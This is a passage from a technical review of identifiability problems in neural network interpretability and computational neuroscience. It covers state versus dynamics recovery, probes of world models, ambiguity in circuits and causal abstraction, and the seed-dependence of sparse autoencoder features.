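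Zang and colleagues simulated 2,600 recordings from this neuron. Some were current-clamp recordings, in which the experimenter sets the current and records the voltage. The rest were voltage-clamp recordings, in which the experimenter sets the voltage and records the current. The networks received 15 milliseconds of current and voltage and had to predict the response over the next 20. The researchers did not use the gates to train the networks or to choose between models.

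The main model had some helpful structure. It had one to six hidden variables between 0 and 1, each moving towards a voltage-dependent target, and its formula for the current resembled the true one. The researchers did not build in the number of gates, the powers in m³h and n⁴, or how the gates depend on voltage.

After training, they ran four tests:

1. **Prediction.** They compared the predicted current or voltage with the true one.
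2. **State recovery.** They fitted a formula that translates the hidden variables and the voltage into values of n, m and h, and checked it on new recordings.
3. **Transfer.** They applied the same formula to kinds of stimulus that were absent from training, such as slow ramps.
4. **Dynamics.** They calculated how fast the translated gates change in the model and compared these rates with the true equations.

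With three hidden variables, the model seemed to have rediscovered the neuron. Going from one variable to three cut the average prediction error from 0.63 to 0.45 standard deviations, and five separate training runs gave almost identical errors. The translated gates matched the true ones with an average R² of 0.995 (a score of 0 is no better than always guessing the average). The other two tests gave a different picture:

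| Hidden variables | All gates, new stimuli (R²) | Value of m, voltage clamp (R²) | Rate of change of m, same moments (R²) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.38 | 0.992 | 0.27 |
| 5 | 0.81 | 0.994 | 0.30 |
| 6 | 0.84 | 0.994 | 0.11 |

Recovering the states of a system means finding the value of each part at each moment. Recovering the dynamics means finding the rule that produces the next values from the current ones. The table shows that a model can recover the states almost perfectly but the dynamics poorly.

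The high scores for m also depend heavily on the voltage. Because m follows the voltage so quickly, a formula that used only the voltage reached an R² of 0.976 under voltage clamp. Under current clamp, the three-variable model's score was 0.89 when the formula used the recorded voltage, but 0.41 when it used the model's predicted voltage. A claim that a network "contains" a hidden quantity is therefore hard to judge without knowing what other inputs the decoding formula used.

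To check whether the test of dynamics was too strict for any model to pass, Zang and colleagues mixed the true gates together in two reversible ways and ran the same analysis on the mixtures. It recovered the rates for m with R² values of 0.995 and 0.97, so it can detect the right dynamics. The gap also appeared in other architectures. From the most accurate predictor, a sequence model called S4D, the analysis recovered m with an R² of 0.993 but its rate of change with only 0.41.

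### How a small error in a state becomes a large error in its rate

Write x for the true value of a gate, x̂ for the translated value, and f(x) = (x_∞ − x)/τ for the true law. The error in the rate of change splits exactly into two parts:

model's rate − f(x) = [model's rate − f(x̂)] + [f(x̂) − f(x)].

The first part is the difference between the model and the true law at the translated value. The second part is −(x̂ − x)/τ, which is minus the error in the state divided by the time constant.

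Suppose that at some moment the m gate has a target of 0.60, a true value of 0.58 and a time constant of 0.1 ms. Its true rate is 0.02/0.1 = 0.2 per ms. If the translated value is 0.60, the state is off by only 0.02, but the true law gives a rate of zero at that value, so the second part of the error is −0.2. If the model's rate is 0.05, the first part is +0.05 and the total error is −0.15. If the model's rate is −0.05, the first part is −0.05 and the total error is −0.25. The same error in the state can therefore occur with different errors in the dynamics.

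For a slow gate with a time constant of 5 ms, an error of 0.02 changes the rate by 0.004 per ms. Slow gates also tend to be further from their targets. At a distance of 0.3, the true rate would be 0.06 per ms, so the error would be about 7%. A fast gate spends most of its time very close to its target, so even a tiny error can be as large as the remaining distance.

In the networks with three hidden variables, the error in m's rate averaged 0.713 times the rate's typical size. The state error contributed 0.678, and the departure from the true law contributed 0.213. Since √(0.678² + 0.213²) ≈ 0.71, the two parts neither cancelled nor reinforced each other much. Most of this error would have remained even if the model had applied the true law to the translated values.

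A separate test under voltage clamp counts against the possible explanation that the networks had the right law and slightly wrong readings. The researchers started both the model and the true equations from the same translated value and compared the next steps, so errors in the state could not explain a difference between them. The R² for the change in m was 0.14 for the three-variable model and 0.34 for S4D, while predicting no change scores about zero.

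The study is seriously limited as evidence about accurate prediction because some of its models did not predict very accurately. With three hidden variables, the error was about 0.15 standard deviations under voltage clamp but 0.76 under current clamp. The results also come from a single simulated neuron with fixed parameters. They show that a model can recover the states well and still learn the dynamics poorly, but not whether this would also happen with a near-perfect predictor.

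### Orbits without Newton's law

Prediction was much better in the planetary study by Vafa and colleagues, whose transformer forecast orbits almost perfectly but gave the wrong forces after further training. They explain the failure with an inductive bias probe. A network's inductive bias is its tendency to learn some patterns rather than others when a few examples fit many. A network that has learned Newtonian mechanics should generalise from a few examples based on the state of the solar system, which consists of positions, relative velocities and masses.

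The probe has three steps:

1. Create many small datasets whose outputs depend only on the true state. For planets, there were 100 datasets of 100 examples each.
2. Train a separate copy of the network on each dataset.
3. Compare the copies' predictions on new inputs. Inputs with similar states should get related predictions, and inputs with different states should not.

As a benchmark, the researchers did the same with a simple model that received the true state directly. The transformer did badly by comparison, often treating very different states alike and very similar states differently.

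They also trained the transformer to output the strength of the force, then used symbolic regression, a search for a short formula that fits the outputs. The search gave a different formula for each of five samples of solar systems. In one, the force was proportional to cos(cos(2.19·m₁)), which does not involve distance. The benchmark model gave Newton's law for all five samples.

Experiments with the board game Othello suggest how a model can predict well while representing the state poorly. Networks trained on lists of moves almost always predicted legal moves. When the researchers trained one further to output the board, it often got the board wrong, but the wrong board allowed exactly the same next moves as the right one. Training on the next move pushes a network to distinguish positions that allow different moves, but does little to make it distinguish boards with the same legal moves.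 Networks that did better on the probe also tended to do better when trained on new tasks about the board, such as predicting which colour had more pieces.

The probe can test only for a world model that someone has specified in advance, as Vafa and colleagues acknowledge. The Algorithmic Bridge's *Harvard and MIT Study* objects to the term "foundation model", which normally means a large model with many uses. This transformer had 109 million parameters and was trained only on orbits, so its failure is weak evidence about general-purpose models.

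A more serious problem is that the probe measures what a network learns when it is trained further. A network could compute something like a force while predicting orbits, but in a form that it does not learn to reuse with a little more training. The benchmark also had an easier task, because it received the velocities and masses, which the transformer had to work out from positions. The researchers did make the task easier in other ways, for instance by supplying two known forces from each test system in the symbolic regression test, which helps with constants such as the masses. The results are therefore good evidence that the network does not generalise using Newton's laws, but weaker evidence about how it predicts orbits.

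The same study included a small test of general-purpose language models from 2025. OpenAI's o3, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro received 450 positions of a planet and 10 force values, without being told that these were forces. Most of their predictions for the missing values were poor. Newer models can do much more when allowed to experiment. In one example from *DiscoverPhysics* (2026), a benchmark built on simulated worlds, Claude Opus 4.7 had 16 rounds of experiments in a two-dimensional world with gravity, then wrote down a law in which the force falls off as 1/r, the two-dimensional counterpart of Newton's law. This was a different task, because the model could choose its experiments and had read about physics in training.

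### Changing the training to recover the law

Liu and colleagues attribute part of the transformer's failure to how positions were encoded. Vafa and colleagues divided each coordinate into 7,000 bins and gave each bin its own list of numbers. These numbers started out random, so neighbouring bins were initially no more alike than distant ones. Even after training, the best linear formula recovered a bin's position from its numbers with an R² of only 0.86. A network that represents positions this imprecisely will struggle to calculate distances, let alone a force that depends on the distance squared.

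Liu and colleagues gave their own networks exact coordinates instead. This removes the need to learn a map, but small errors build up with each step until the planet falls into the sun or flies away. Adding random noise to the past positions during training taught the networks to correct such errors. With a suitable amount of noise, these networks predicted better than ones that used bins.

Even so, the force law did not emerge until the researchers also limited the networks to the last two positions. They chose this limit because Newton's equations need only two positions, so they used some knowledge of the answer.

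The evidence for the force is also weaker than an R² of 0.999 suggests. For a short time step Δt, Newtonian motion satisfies

next position ≈ 2·(current position) − (previous position) + Δt²·acceleration.

The acceleration is therefore a fixed linear combination of the two inputs and the correct output. A linear formula can recover the components of the force from any accurate network that keeps these three quantities in its activity, whether or not the network calculates a force as a separate step. *Is a Linear Probe Evidence of a Linear Representation?* (2026) makes the related point that R² can be high whether the recovered quantity dominates a network's activity or accounts for a small share of it.

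Later in the year, Christou, Kar and colleagues (2026), in *Where Structure Enters a World Model*, kept the bins and added physical information to the training. They then trained each network further on 25 known forces per orbit and compared the directions of its predicted forces with the true directions, on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement. A plain network scored 0.34, and the best of nine versions scored 0.54. The best version used positions relative to the star and an extra training objective that tied changes in the network's activity to the planet's movement. Its score is a clear improvement but still poor, since the force always points straight at the star. The comparison also relies on a single pretraining run of each version.

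In this study, networks with better forecasts did not always follow physical laws more closely. Real orbits conserve angular momentum, a measure of how much a body is revolving. Adding a component that worked with the distances and relative motions of the bodies cut the squared error in position from 0.20 to 0.06, but increased the drift in angular momentum from 0.45 to 0.61. Selecting the network with the best forecasts would therefore have favored one that violated a conservation law more severely.

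### Can similarity scores pick out the right architecture?

Neuroscientists often compare artificial networks with the visual system by showing both the same images. They then rank the networks by how closely their activity matches that of recorded neurons. Some have used these rankings to help argue that vision depends on recurrent connections. *System Identification of Neural Systems* (Han, Poggio and Cheung, 2023) found that most networks score almost the same on recordings from macaques, even when their architectures differ greatly. Either the architectures model the brain equally well, or the scores don't measure the differences between them.

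To test this, the researchers replaced the brain with artificial "target" networks whose architecture they knew. The six candidate models included convolutional networks (which apply the same small filters across an image), a recurrent network called CORnet-S, and a transformer. Each target had the same architecture as one candidate but, in almost every case, different random starting weights. The researchers recorded 3,000 units from each layer of the target without noise, which is far more favourable than a real experiment.

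They tested two common scores. The first uses linear regression to predict each unit in the target from a layer of the candidate. The second, centred kernel alignment (CKA), checks whether images that produce similar activity in one network also do so in the other.

Regression identified the right architecture for most layers, but not for several layers of three of the targets. In one case, the best match for ResNet18, which has no recurrent connections, was the recurrent CORnet-S. A neuroscientist who got the same result from a brain might have taken it as evidence of recurrence. CKA gave the right architecture the highest score in every case, although some wrong ones came close. The margin grew when the researchers recorded every unit.

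These results depend on the true architecture being among the candidates, which no one expects for a brain. To test whether the scores can at least identify a general design, Han and colleagues compared 12 convolutional networks and 14 transformers with three new targets, none of which was among the candidates. Scores varied so much within each group that the groups overlapped in almost every layer. By CKA, the two groups' scores did not differ significantly in seven layers of a convolutional target and seven layers of a transformer target. A researcher who tested one network of each kind could easily have reached the wrong conclusion.

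The architectures were easier to tell apart with photographs and pictures of objects than with textures and noise, which researchers often use to study early visual areas. The comparison is not quite fair, because there were only 135 texture and noise images and at least 3,000 of every other type.

Scores may also be close to the highest they can reach. By the regression measure, AlexNet, an early convolutional network, predicted the macaque recordings about as well as it predicted another AlexNet trained from different starting weights. If even the correct architecture would score no higher, researchers cannot identify it by looking for a higher score.

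### Predicting new neurons from a few trials

A common test for models of neural activity is co-smoothing. The researcher fits a model with latent variables to a population of neurons, then uses it to predict the activity of some of those neurons on new trials from the activity of the others. This is harder than reproducing the input, because the model has to capture something that the neurons share.

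Dabholkar and Barak (2025), in *When predict can also explain*, tested whether success at this task means the latent variables are right. Their teacher was a recurrent network trained on the two-channel flip-flop task, so it had four stable states. They generated artificial spikes from it and trained 30 students with 3 to 64 latent variables each. They then tried to calculate the teacher's state from each student's latent variables, and vice versa.

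The students that predicted unseen neurons well contained the teacher's state. The reverse calculation, from the teacher's state to the student's, worked for some of these students and failed for others, and the prediction score did not distinguish the two groups. The students for which it failed had superfluous dynamics, meaning latent activity that corresponded to nothing in the teacher. One had the four stable states plus variation that the teacher lacked. Co-smoothing did not penalise this because the student could learn to predict neurons without using the extra activity.

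Dabholkar and Barak's remedy, few-shot co-smoothing, is to limit how much the model can learn about what to ignore. They freeze the latent variables and set aside a group of neurons, then fit a new readout for these neurons from only a few trials and test it on other trials.

A small example shows why superfluous activity can lead to wrong predictions. Suppose a neuron's activity equals the teacher's state z. The good student has z as its only latent variable, and the bad student has z and an irrelevant variable s. The single training example has z = 1, s = 1 and activity 1. The good student's readout must give z a weight of 1, which is correct. For the bad student, any two weights that add up to 1 fit the example, and a standard rule picks the smallest weights, 0.5 and 0.5. If the next trial has z = 1 and s = −1, the good student correctly predicts 1, but the bad student predicts 0.

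A second example, with z = 1, s = −1 and activity 1, would fix the bad student's weights at 1 and 0. With enough data, the two students predict equally well, so ordinary co-smoothing cannot distinguish them. Similarly, with discrete states, a student that splits one true state into two must learn each neuron's firing rate twice, from half as much data each time.

In the teacher-student experiment, fitting readouts to just two trials was enough to distinguish students with almost identical co-smoothing scores. Those with higher few-shot scores tended to have fewer superfluous dynamics. Few-shot scores can also differ greatly between models fitted to real data. Two transformers fitted to recordings from a monkey's motor cortex had co-smoothing scores of 0.341 and 0.342, where 0 means no better than predicting each neuron's average rate. With readouts fitted to 64 trials, they scored 0.292 and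 0.012.

No one knows the true latent variables of a monkey's brain, so Dabholkar and Barak checked this result indirectly. They reasoned that all good models should contain the true state, while each bad model has its own superfluous activity. If a model has little superfluous activity, its latent variables should therefore be easy to calculate from those of other models. Across four sets of recordings, models whose latent variables were easier to calculate in this way also tended to have higher few-shot scores. This check would not detect an error that all the models share.

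Dabholkar and Barak caution that few-shot scores are comparable only between models with the same kind of readout. The test also detects only superfluous activity, so a simple but wrong model can pass. For example, the one-unit student that learned a false self-connection from a feedforward chain had no spare variables for it to detect.

### Predicting under new conditions

A model that relies on the wrong mechanism is more likely to fail when conditions change. For example, *Discovering Mechanistic Models of Neural Activity* (2026) reports that, in a simulated zebrafish, models with top accuracy on ordinary test data failed on new kinds of stimulus. Christou and colleagues found that their most accurate network on ordinary orbits was no longer the most accurate on very elongated orbits or in longer forecasts.

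Whether a test exposes a wrong mechanism depends on what the test changes. Zang and colleagues trained two versions of a method that searches for simple equations, one with access to the experimenter's input and one without. The gates were equally easy to recover from both versions. Under current clamp, the version without the input predicted rates of change on new stimuli quite well, with an R² of 0.79. Under voltage clamp, its R² was about zero, while the version with the input reached 0.63. Testing only on new stimuli under current clamp would not have exposed this failure.

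A new condition is therefore useful when the candidate mechanisms predict different things in it. Two networks could both predict undisturbed orbits almost perfectly, one by calculating each step from the last two positions and the other by fitting an ellipse to the last hundred. If a collision knocked a planet onto a new orbit, the first network could predict correctly as soon as the last two positions both came after the collision. The second would mix positions from the old and new orbits for much longer.

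Even under new conditions, a model's predictions have to be tested on the right quantity. On stimuli absent from training, the three-variable neuron model predicted the value of m under voltage clamp with an R² of 0.98, but its R² for the rate of change of m was 0.06.

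## If every weight is known, is the explanation of a network unique?

Researchers can read every weight in a trained network, so a wrong explanation can't be due to missing measurements. They still have to decide which parts of the network matter for a behaviour and what the numbers passing between those parts represent, such as "A or B" or a planet's acceleration. Two researchers looking at the same weights can differ on both decisions.

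Méloux and colleagues tested whether the usual standards of mechanistic interpretability allow only one explanation of a network. They trained networks on simple Boolean functions such as XOR, which is true when exactly one of its two inputs is true. The networks were small enough for a computer to check every candidate explanation, so the results did not depend on how well a search method worked.

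### Circuit first or algorithm first

Researchers look for explanations in two ways, which Méloux and colleagues call "where-then-what" and "what-then-where".

In the where-then-what strategy, researchers start with a circuit and then work out what it computes. They judge the circuit by its **circuit error**, the share of inputs on which its output, when run by itself, differs from the whole network's. XOR has four possible inputs, so a circuit that differs from the network on one of them has an error of 25%. To interpret the circuit, researchers propose an algorithm and a mapping, which translates each unit's activations into values in the algorithm (for example, "above 0.5 means true"). The mapping is **consistent** if, on every input, each translated activation equals the value the algorithm computes at that step.

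In the what-then-where strategy, researchers begin with an algorithm and look for places in the network that behave like its intermediate values. They test these with interchange interventions, in which they run the network on one input but replace a component's activation with the one it has on another input. They make the same substitution in the algorithm and compare the two outputs. The **interchange accuracy** is the share of these tests in which the outputs match.

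### Two readings of one neuron

The following network computes XOR with two hidden ReLU units, where A and B are 1 if true and 0 if false:

h₁ = ReLU(A + B), h₂ = ReLU(A + B − 0.5), y = 3h₁ − 4h₂.

| True inputs | h₁ | h₂ | y |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| One | 1 | 0.5 | 1 |
| Both | 2 | 1.5 | 0 |

Unit h₁ has three levels of activity, and a reader who wants to translate them into true and false has to decide where to draw the line. If 1 and 2 both count as true, h₁ computes "A or B". If only 2 counts as true, it computes "A and B". The same choice arises for h₂, which leads to two interpretations of the network:

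- In the OR reading, h₁ is "A or B", h₂ is "A and B", and the answer is "h₁ and not h₂".
- In the AND reading, h₁ is "A and B", h₂ is "A or B", and the answer is "h₂ and not h₁".

Both are consistent on all four inputs. Circuit error cannot choose between them either, because they describe the same circuit.

An interchange intervention can distinguish the OR reading from the AND reading. Suppose that only A is true, so h₁ is 1 and h₂ is 0.5, and an experimenter sets h₁ to 0, its value when neither A nor B is true. The output becomes 3 × 0 − 4 × 0.5 = −2, which is false if only outputs above 0.5 count as true. The OR reading predicts this, since the experimenter has switched "A or B" from true to false. Under the AND reading, h₁ was already false, so the output should have stayed true. Over all 16 pairs of inputs, the interchange accuracy for h₁ is 100% under the OR reading and 37.5% under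 the AND reading. The AND reading predicts the output correctly only when the two inputs in a pair give h₁ the same activation, so that the swap changes nothing.

Interchange interventions are therefore a much stricter test than consistency, but several explanations can still pass it. If another layer copied h₁ and h₂ before the output, an explanation could place "A or B" in either layer and have perfect interchange accuracy. Méloux and colleagues found this kind of ambiguity in trained networks, and they also found different algorithms that aligned with the same network.

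### What the count includes

In a network trained on XOR, Méloux and colleagues found 85 perfect circuits, with an average of 535.8 consistent interpretations each, or about 45,500 in total. Starting from algorithms, they found 159 minimal mappings with perfect interchange accuracy. A minimal mapping assigns no unnecessary units to any step of the algorithm. The number of explanations grew steeply with the network's width. It fell when the network had to learn several functions at once, presumably because this left less spare capacity. A network trained on images of digits had 3,209 valid circuits.

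These counts make the disagreement look larger than it is. A circuit may contain connections that make no difference, and each way of including or omitting them counts as a separate circuit. Six such connections turn one circuit into 2⁶ = 64. Interpretations multiply in the same way. Someone who reverses which activations of h₁ count as true will read it as "neither A nor B" instead of "A or B", and can adjust the next step to match. If nine units can each be read in both directions, the same computation has 2⁹ = 512 interpretations.

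Other explanations do conflict. Suppose a network computes XOR twice, in two groups with no units in common, and adds the results. Each group gives the right answer without the other, so each is a circuit with zero error. Anyone who found only one group and concluded that it was how the network computes XOR would be wrong, because the other group computes it too. A circuit error of zero shows only that the group is sufficient. Removing the group would reveal the mistake, because the network would still work.

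*Characterizing Mechanistic Uniqueness and Identifiability Through Circuit Analysis* trained small networks on Boolean tasks under different conditions to study when equivalent circuits arise. Wider hidden layers led to significantly more equivalent circuits, in line with the earlier result. Methods that encourage sparse networks, such as a penalty on the absolute size of the weights, were only weakly correlated with uniqueness. Simplifying the task reduced the networks to one causal pathway but increased the number of redundant circuits. The number of circuits is therefore a poor guide to the number of mechanisms.

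Stricter tests can rule out more candidate explanations, but more than one may remain. In *Comparing Across Possible Worlds*, counterfactual tests narrowed the choice further than observation or intervention alone, but did not determine which connections belonged to the circuit.

Researchers cannot count every circuit in a language model, so they have to look for rival circuits one at a time. *All Circuits Lead to Rome* did this on common benchmarks and found circuits that performed well but shared very little structure. One subgraph had only three connections, and none was indispensable. So the problem persists in larger networks. But low overlap does not show whether the circuits compute the answer in different ways, which another group of researchers tested.

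### Seventy-five circuits for copying a word

*Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (Bayat Makou, Niu and colleagues, 2026) studied five models from Pythia, a family of language models with public training data. The models had between 70 million and 1.4 billion parameters. In the word-copying task, a model reads five unrelated words, a target word, ten distracting words and then the first five words again, and should continue with the target. The rule is the same for rare and common words. To see whether the circuits would still differ, the researchers drew the words from four frequency bands, plus a control that mixed them.

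They used ACDC, a method that tests a network's connections one at a time. ACDC replaces the signal in a connection with the signal from a corrupted prompt, in which random words replace the repeated ones. If this barely changes the output, ACDC discards the connection. They ran ACDC three times for each combination of five models and five sets of words, which produced 75 circuits.

They measured the overlap between two circuits as the number of shared connections divided by the number in at least one of them. They also took the connections found under all five conditions, added those found only in one band, and measured how much accuracy rose.

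| Model | Overlap, same band | Overlap, different bands | Gain on own band (points) | Gain on other bands (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 70M | 79.5% | 76.3% | 12.2 | 9.9 |
| 160M | 58.9% | 55.7% | 30.4 | 28.2 |
| 410M | 44.6% | 43.0% | 45.0 | 43.4 |
| 1B | 47.8% | 46.5% | 51.3 | 48.5 |
| 1.4B | 38.5% | 36.6% | 75.6 | 73.3 |

In the largest model, a circuit for rare words and one for common words share only about a third of their connections, but two circuits for the same band overlap hardly any more. Most of the difference comes from the search, so the low overlap doesn't show that the model has two mechanisms. If two connections can do the same job, ACDC can discard either of them but must then keep the other, and small differences in the prompts determine which one it keeps.

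The gains in accuracy support this. Connections that seemed specific to rare words helped almost as much with common ones, while the same number of random connections added only 1 to 3 points. In all but the smallest model, the connections found under at least three of the five conditions closed at least 99% of the accuracy gap between the shared core and the full circuits.

The shared core also makes sense as a mechanism, because it contains most of the attention heads that earlier research linked to copying. Some of these heads record which word came before each position. Others, called induction heads, use this record to find an earlier occurrence of the current word and copy what followed it.

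Bayat Makou and colleagues checked that their tests could detect two mechanisms where two exist. They trained small transformers to follow one of two rules, depending on a cue, and confirmed, by removing components, that the rules relied on different parts of the network. The circuits differed in structure and function. In a smaller study of subject–verb agreement in the Pythia models, as in the copying task, the circuits looked different but transferred well.

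The evidence for a single mechanism is strong but incomplete. In the largest model, circuits found with common words reached only 71.7% accuracy on rare words, while circuits found with rare words reached 92.1% on common words. The researchers plausibly attribute this gap to the smaller size of the common-word circuits, but it means the circuits are not fully interchangeable. Circuits also did slightly better on the band of words they were found with, and this advantage was statistically significant under the main method. It vanished when the researchers set discarded signals to zero, a harsh intervention that left the larger models close to chance. When they used average signals instead, the advantage grew to between 5 and 7 points in the three largest models but was no longer significant.

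In interchange interventions, swapping activity between prompts with rare and common words made the output follow the new activity at least 94% of the time in all but the smallest model, almost exactly as often as swaps within a frequency band. This shows that the models represent the answer in the same form for rare and common words. It is weaker evidence about how they compute it, because a swap in a late layer may just transfer a finished answer.

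The way researchers test a circuit can keep them from noticing that its list of connections is partly arbitrary. Many studies keep all the outgoing connections of every component in the circuit, including those the search discarded, so two circuits with the same components but different connections would look equally good. In the largest model, keeping the discarded connections raised the shared core's accuracy by 85 percentage points.

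A single behaviour sometimes has several mechanisms. *Data-driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models* (2026) argues that averaging over many examples can merge these mechanisms into one circuit that describes none of them well. Its method groups the examples before looking for circuits. In Llama 3.1 8B, a circuit for sums with three numbers also worked for sums with two, but the circuit for two numbers did not work for three. For some other pairs of tasks, neither task's circuit worked for the other task. A researcher who expects one circuit per task can therefore mistakenly split one mechanism into many or blend several into one.

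A general answer would need a rule for when two explanations are the same. Sun and Toneva (2026), in *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks*, point out that the field has no precise notion of a valid interpretation. They instead propose studying whether two models share an interpretation.

### Aligning a network with any algorithm

An interchange intervention requires a map of where the network stores each of the algorithm's values. The XOR example used the simplest kind, with one unit per value. Real networks often spread a value over many units, so researchers allow the map to combine units. They apply a reversible transformation φ to a layer's activations h and assign some of the new coordinates to each value in the algorithm. To intervene, they compute φ(h), replace the chosen coordinates with those from another input, and convert the result back with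 φ⁻¹. The usual method, distributed alignment search, restricts φ to rotations and reflections and adjusts it to make the network and algorithm agree as often as possible.

Nothing in the theory behind this method, called causal abstraction, requires φ to be so simple. Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, asked what happens if φ can be any reversible function. They proved that any algorithm for a task then aligns perfectly with any network, under five assumptions:

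- The possible inputs can be listed one by one, as finite strings of text can.
- Every layer preserves all information about the input, so different inputs always produce different activations.
- In every layer, each possible output has some activation that would produce it.
- The network has enough layers and units to accommodate the algorithm's steps in the right order.
- The network solves the task.

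Sutter and colleagues prove that the second assumption almost surely holds for transformers with random weights, if we ignore rounding. The third can fail in theory, because a narrow output layer may be unable to make some outputs the most likely, but this seems rare in practice.

The theorem holds because an unrestricted map can work like a lookup table. It can identify the input that produced an activation, compute the algorithm's output for that input, and substitute an activation that makes the network produce that output. The explanation then attributes to the network a computation that the map performs.

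One algorithm for XOR first computes "A without B" and "B without A". In the XOR network, both hidden units depend only on A + B, so their activity is the same when only A is true as when only B is true. No map can find "A without B" in this layer, so the alignment correctly fails. Adding a third unit, h₃ = 0.001·A, with an output weight of zero doesn't change the network's answers, but it gives every input a different pattern of activity. A flexible enough map can use h₃ to tell the two cases apart and set h₁ and h₂ to produce the right output after any swap. The alignment is then perfect, even though the network still computes its answers in the same way.

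Sutter and colleagues then tested whether a computer could find such maps in practice. In one task, a network with three layers of 16 units received four short lists of numbers and had to determine whether "the first two match" and "the last two match" were both true or both false. When the researchers used rotations as maps, an algorithm that checks the two pairs separately aligned well with the early layers but much less well with the third, which seemed to show where the network checked the pairs. When they used small reversible neural networks as maps, the alignment was nearly perfect in every layer. It exceeded 80% even in a network with random weights.

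They found the same with language models. The task was to complete sentences such as "Friends Juana and Kristi found a mango at the bar. Kristi gave it to". The algorithm they tested identifies the order of the names and uses it to choose the answer. With a flexible map, this algorithm reached 100% interchange accuracy in untrained Pythia models of every size, although these models could not do the task at all. The result goes beyond the theorem, which assumes that the network solves the task. In the two smallest models, training made the alignment worse.

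Another algorithm for the matching task never exceeded about 50% accuracy, even with a flexible map. The researchers attribute this to the map's limited capacity. Accuracy was also low when they tested the maps for the sentence task on names that had not appeared in training. A correct account of how a model handles names should also work for new names, so testing on unfamiliar inputs can expose at least some false alignments.

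The obvious response is to restrict the map. Sutter and colleagues suggest using only linear maps if there is reason to believe that the network stores the relevant quantities linearly. In the largest Pythia model they tested, linear maps aligned well only after training, and the alignment improved roughly as the model got better at the task. A good test should behave this way, but the researchers say they cannot formalize this intuition. Linear maps also sometimes scored higher than the network's own accuracy, which suggests that even linear maps can learn part of the task.

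Restricting the map therefore makes the test meaningful by adding an assumption, just as assuming a = 2 made b identifiable in ab = 6. If the network stores something in a non-linear form, a linear map will miss it. High interchange accuracy is hard to judge unless a study also reports what kind of map it used and how well the same map did on an untrained network.

### Features that depend on the random seed

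Circuits and maps need parts to refer to. Many researchers do not use neurons as the parts because a single neuron often responds to several unrelated things. They instead train a sparse autoencoder, a second network that rewrites the activations of the first as combinations of a few learned features. It approximates an activation vector x as

x ≈ f₁d₁ + f₂d₂ + … + f_k·d_k.

Each d is a direction of length 1, and each f is zero or positive and says how strongly that feature is present. The number of features k is usually far larger than the number of entries in x. In the classic version, training minimises

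‖x − (f₁d₁ + … + f_k·d_k)‖² + λ(f₁ + … + f_k),

where the first term is the reconstruction error and the second is a penalty that keeps most of the f's at zero. A newer version, TopK, has no such penalty and simply keeps a fixed number of the largest f's.

Several sets of features can do equally well on this objective. Suppose part of a model's activity lies on a circle, like the numbers in the modular addition networks, with all angles equally common. Four features at 0°, 90°, 180° and 270° can reconstruct every point exactly, and so can four features at 30°, 120°, 210° and 300°. Both sets have the same average penalty, about 1.27λ. But a point at 0° is represented by one feature in the first set and by two in the second, with strengths of 0.87 and 0.5. Since the data determine only the plane that contains the circle, which directions in that plane become features depends on the random starting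 weights.

*Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features* (Paulo and Belrose, 2025) compares autoencoders that differ only in their random starting weights. Two autoencoders with 131,000 features each, trained on activations from one layer of Llama 3 8B, shared only 30% of their features. Features also differed between runs in three language models and several kinds of autoencoder. Autoencoders with the classic sparsity penalty were more stable than TopK autoencoders, even at the same level of sparsity. Paulo and Belrose conclude that the features are a useful way to break down activity but should not be treated as a complete list of what the model uses.

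The missing 70% may matter less than it seems. *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces* (Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues, 2026) estimated how likely each feature was to reappear in another training run. The stable features carried most of the information needed to reconstruct the activations and predict the next word. The unstable ones had little effect individually and mostly responded to rare surface details of the text. In artificial data with known features, the autoencoders recovered the right subspace but divided it into different features each time, as in the circle example. So a claim about a whole subspace can be reproducible even when a claim about one direction in it is not.

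The number of features also affects what an autoencoder learns. A model might store three colours and three shapes in six perpendicular directions, and represent a red square as "red" plus "square". An autoencoder with six features can learn one for each colour and shape, which gives a penalty of 2λ per object. With nine features, it can learn a separate feature for each combination. A red square then needs only one feature, with a strength of √2, so the penalty falls to 1.41λ. The larger autoencoder does better on its objective by describing the model less accurately, since the model has no separate direction for red squares.

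*Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis* (Leask, Bussmann et al., 2025) showed that larger autoencoders for real language models behave somewhat like this. Some of their features captured information that smaller autoencoders had missed. Others were combinations of simpler features. For example, a feature for Einstein broke down into parts such as "scientist", "Germany" and "famous person". No size of autoencoder therefore gave a complete list of basic features.

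### The case for neurons

A network's own neurons do not depend on a random seed chosen by the researcher. In a transformer, "neurons" usually means the hidden units of the feedforward (MLP) layers, which alternate with attention layers. They are also less arbitrary parts than the entries of an attention head's queries and keys, because mixing neurons together would generally change the network's output.

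Researchers moved away from explaining networks in terms of neurons because many neurons seemed to have no single meaning. Anthropic (2023) argued that the neuron is not a natural unit for human understanding, citing a neuron in the image model InceptionV1 that responds to both cat faces and the fronts of cars. The leading explanation was superposition, in which a network that represents more concepts than it has neurons uses the same neurons for unrelated concepts. If so, the network could have combined the concepts in many other ways, and which ones share a neuron would be mostly accidental.

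In October 2026, Cammarata argued in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* that the field had misread this evidence. In his account, the late layers of InceptionV1 were hard to understand because of problems with the architecture, which weak interpretability tools made worse. After later improvements to the architecture, with the same model size and training data, 99% to 100% of the neurons in the last layer became easy to interpret. Superposition is unlikely to explain the original confusion if a network with the same number of neurons can work without it.

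Cammarata estimates that about 90% of neurons in language models have one main job, counting each neuron's positive and negative activations separately. A neuron with two unrelated jobs can therefore still be included in the 90% if it uses one sign for each. The companion paper *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026) reports that neurons are sparse, can be described concisely and fire predictably. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (Arora, Wu and colleagues) also found that neurons give descriptions as sparse as those from autoencoders, which removes one of the main reasons for training an autoencoder.

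Support also came in November from Anthropic's fellowship programme, where Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, looked at what each neuron adds to the model's output as well as what makes it fire. One neuron in Llama 3.1 8B fires for two seemingly unrelated things, the password-cracking tool John the Ripper and the fourth Gospel's author, and in both cases it makes the word "John" more likely. Shone and Dunlap found that a neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at once in about 1% or fewer of the cases they sampled. This is a weaker claim than that each neuron has one meaning overall, since a neuron could contribute one concept in one sentence and an unrelated one in the next.

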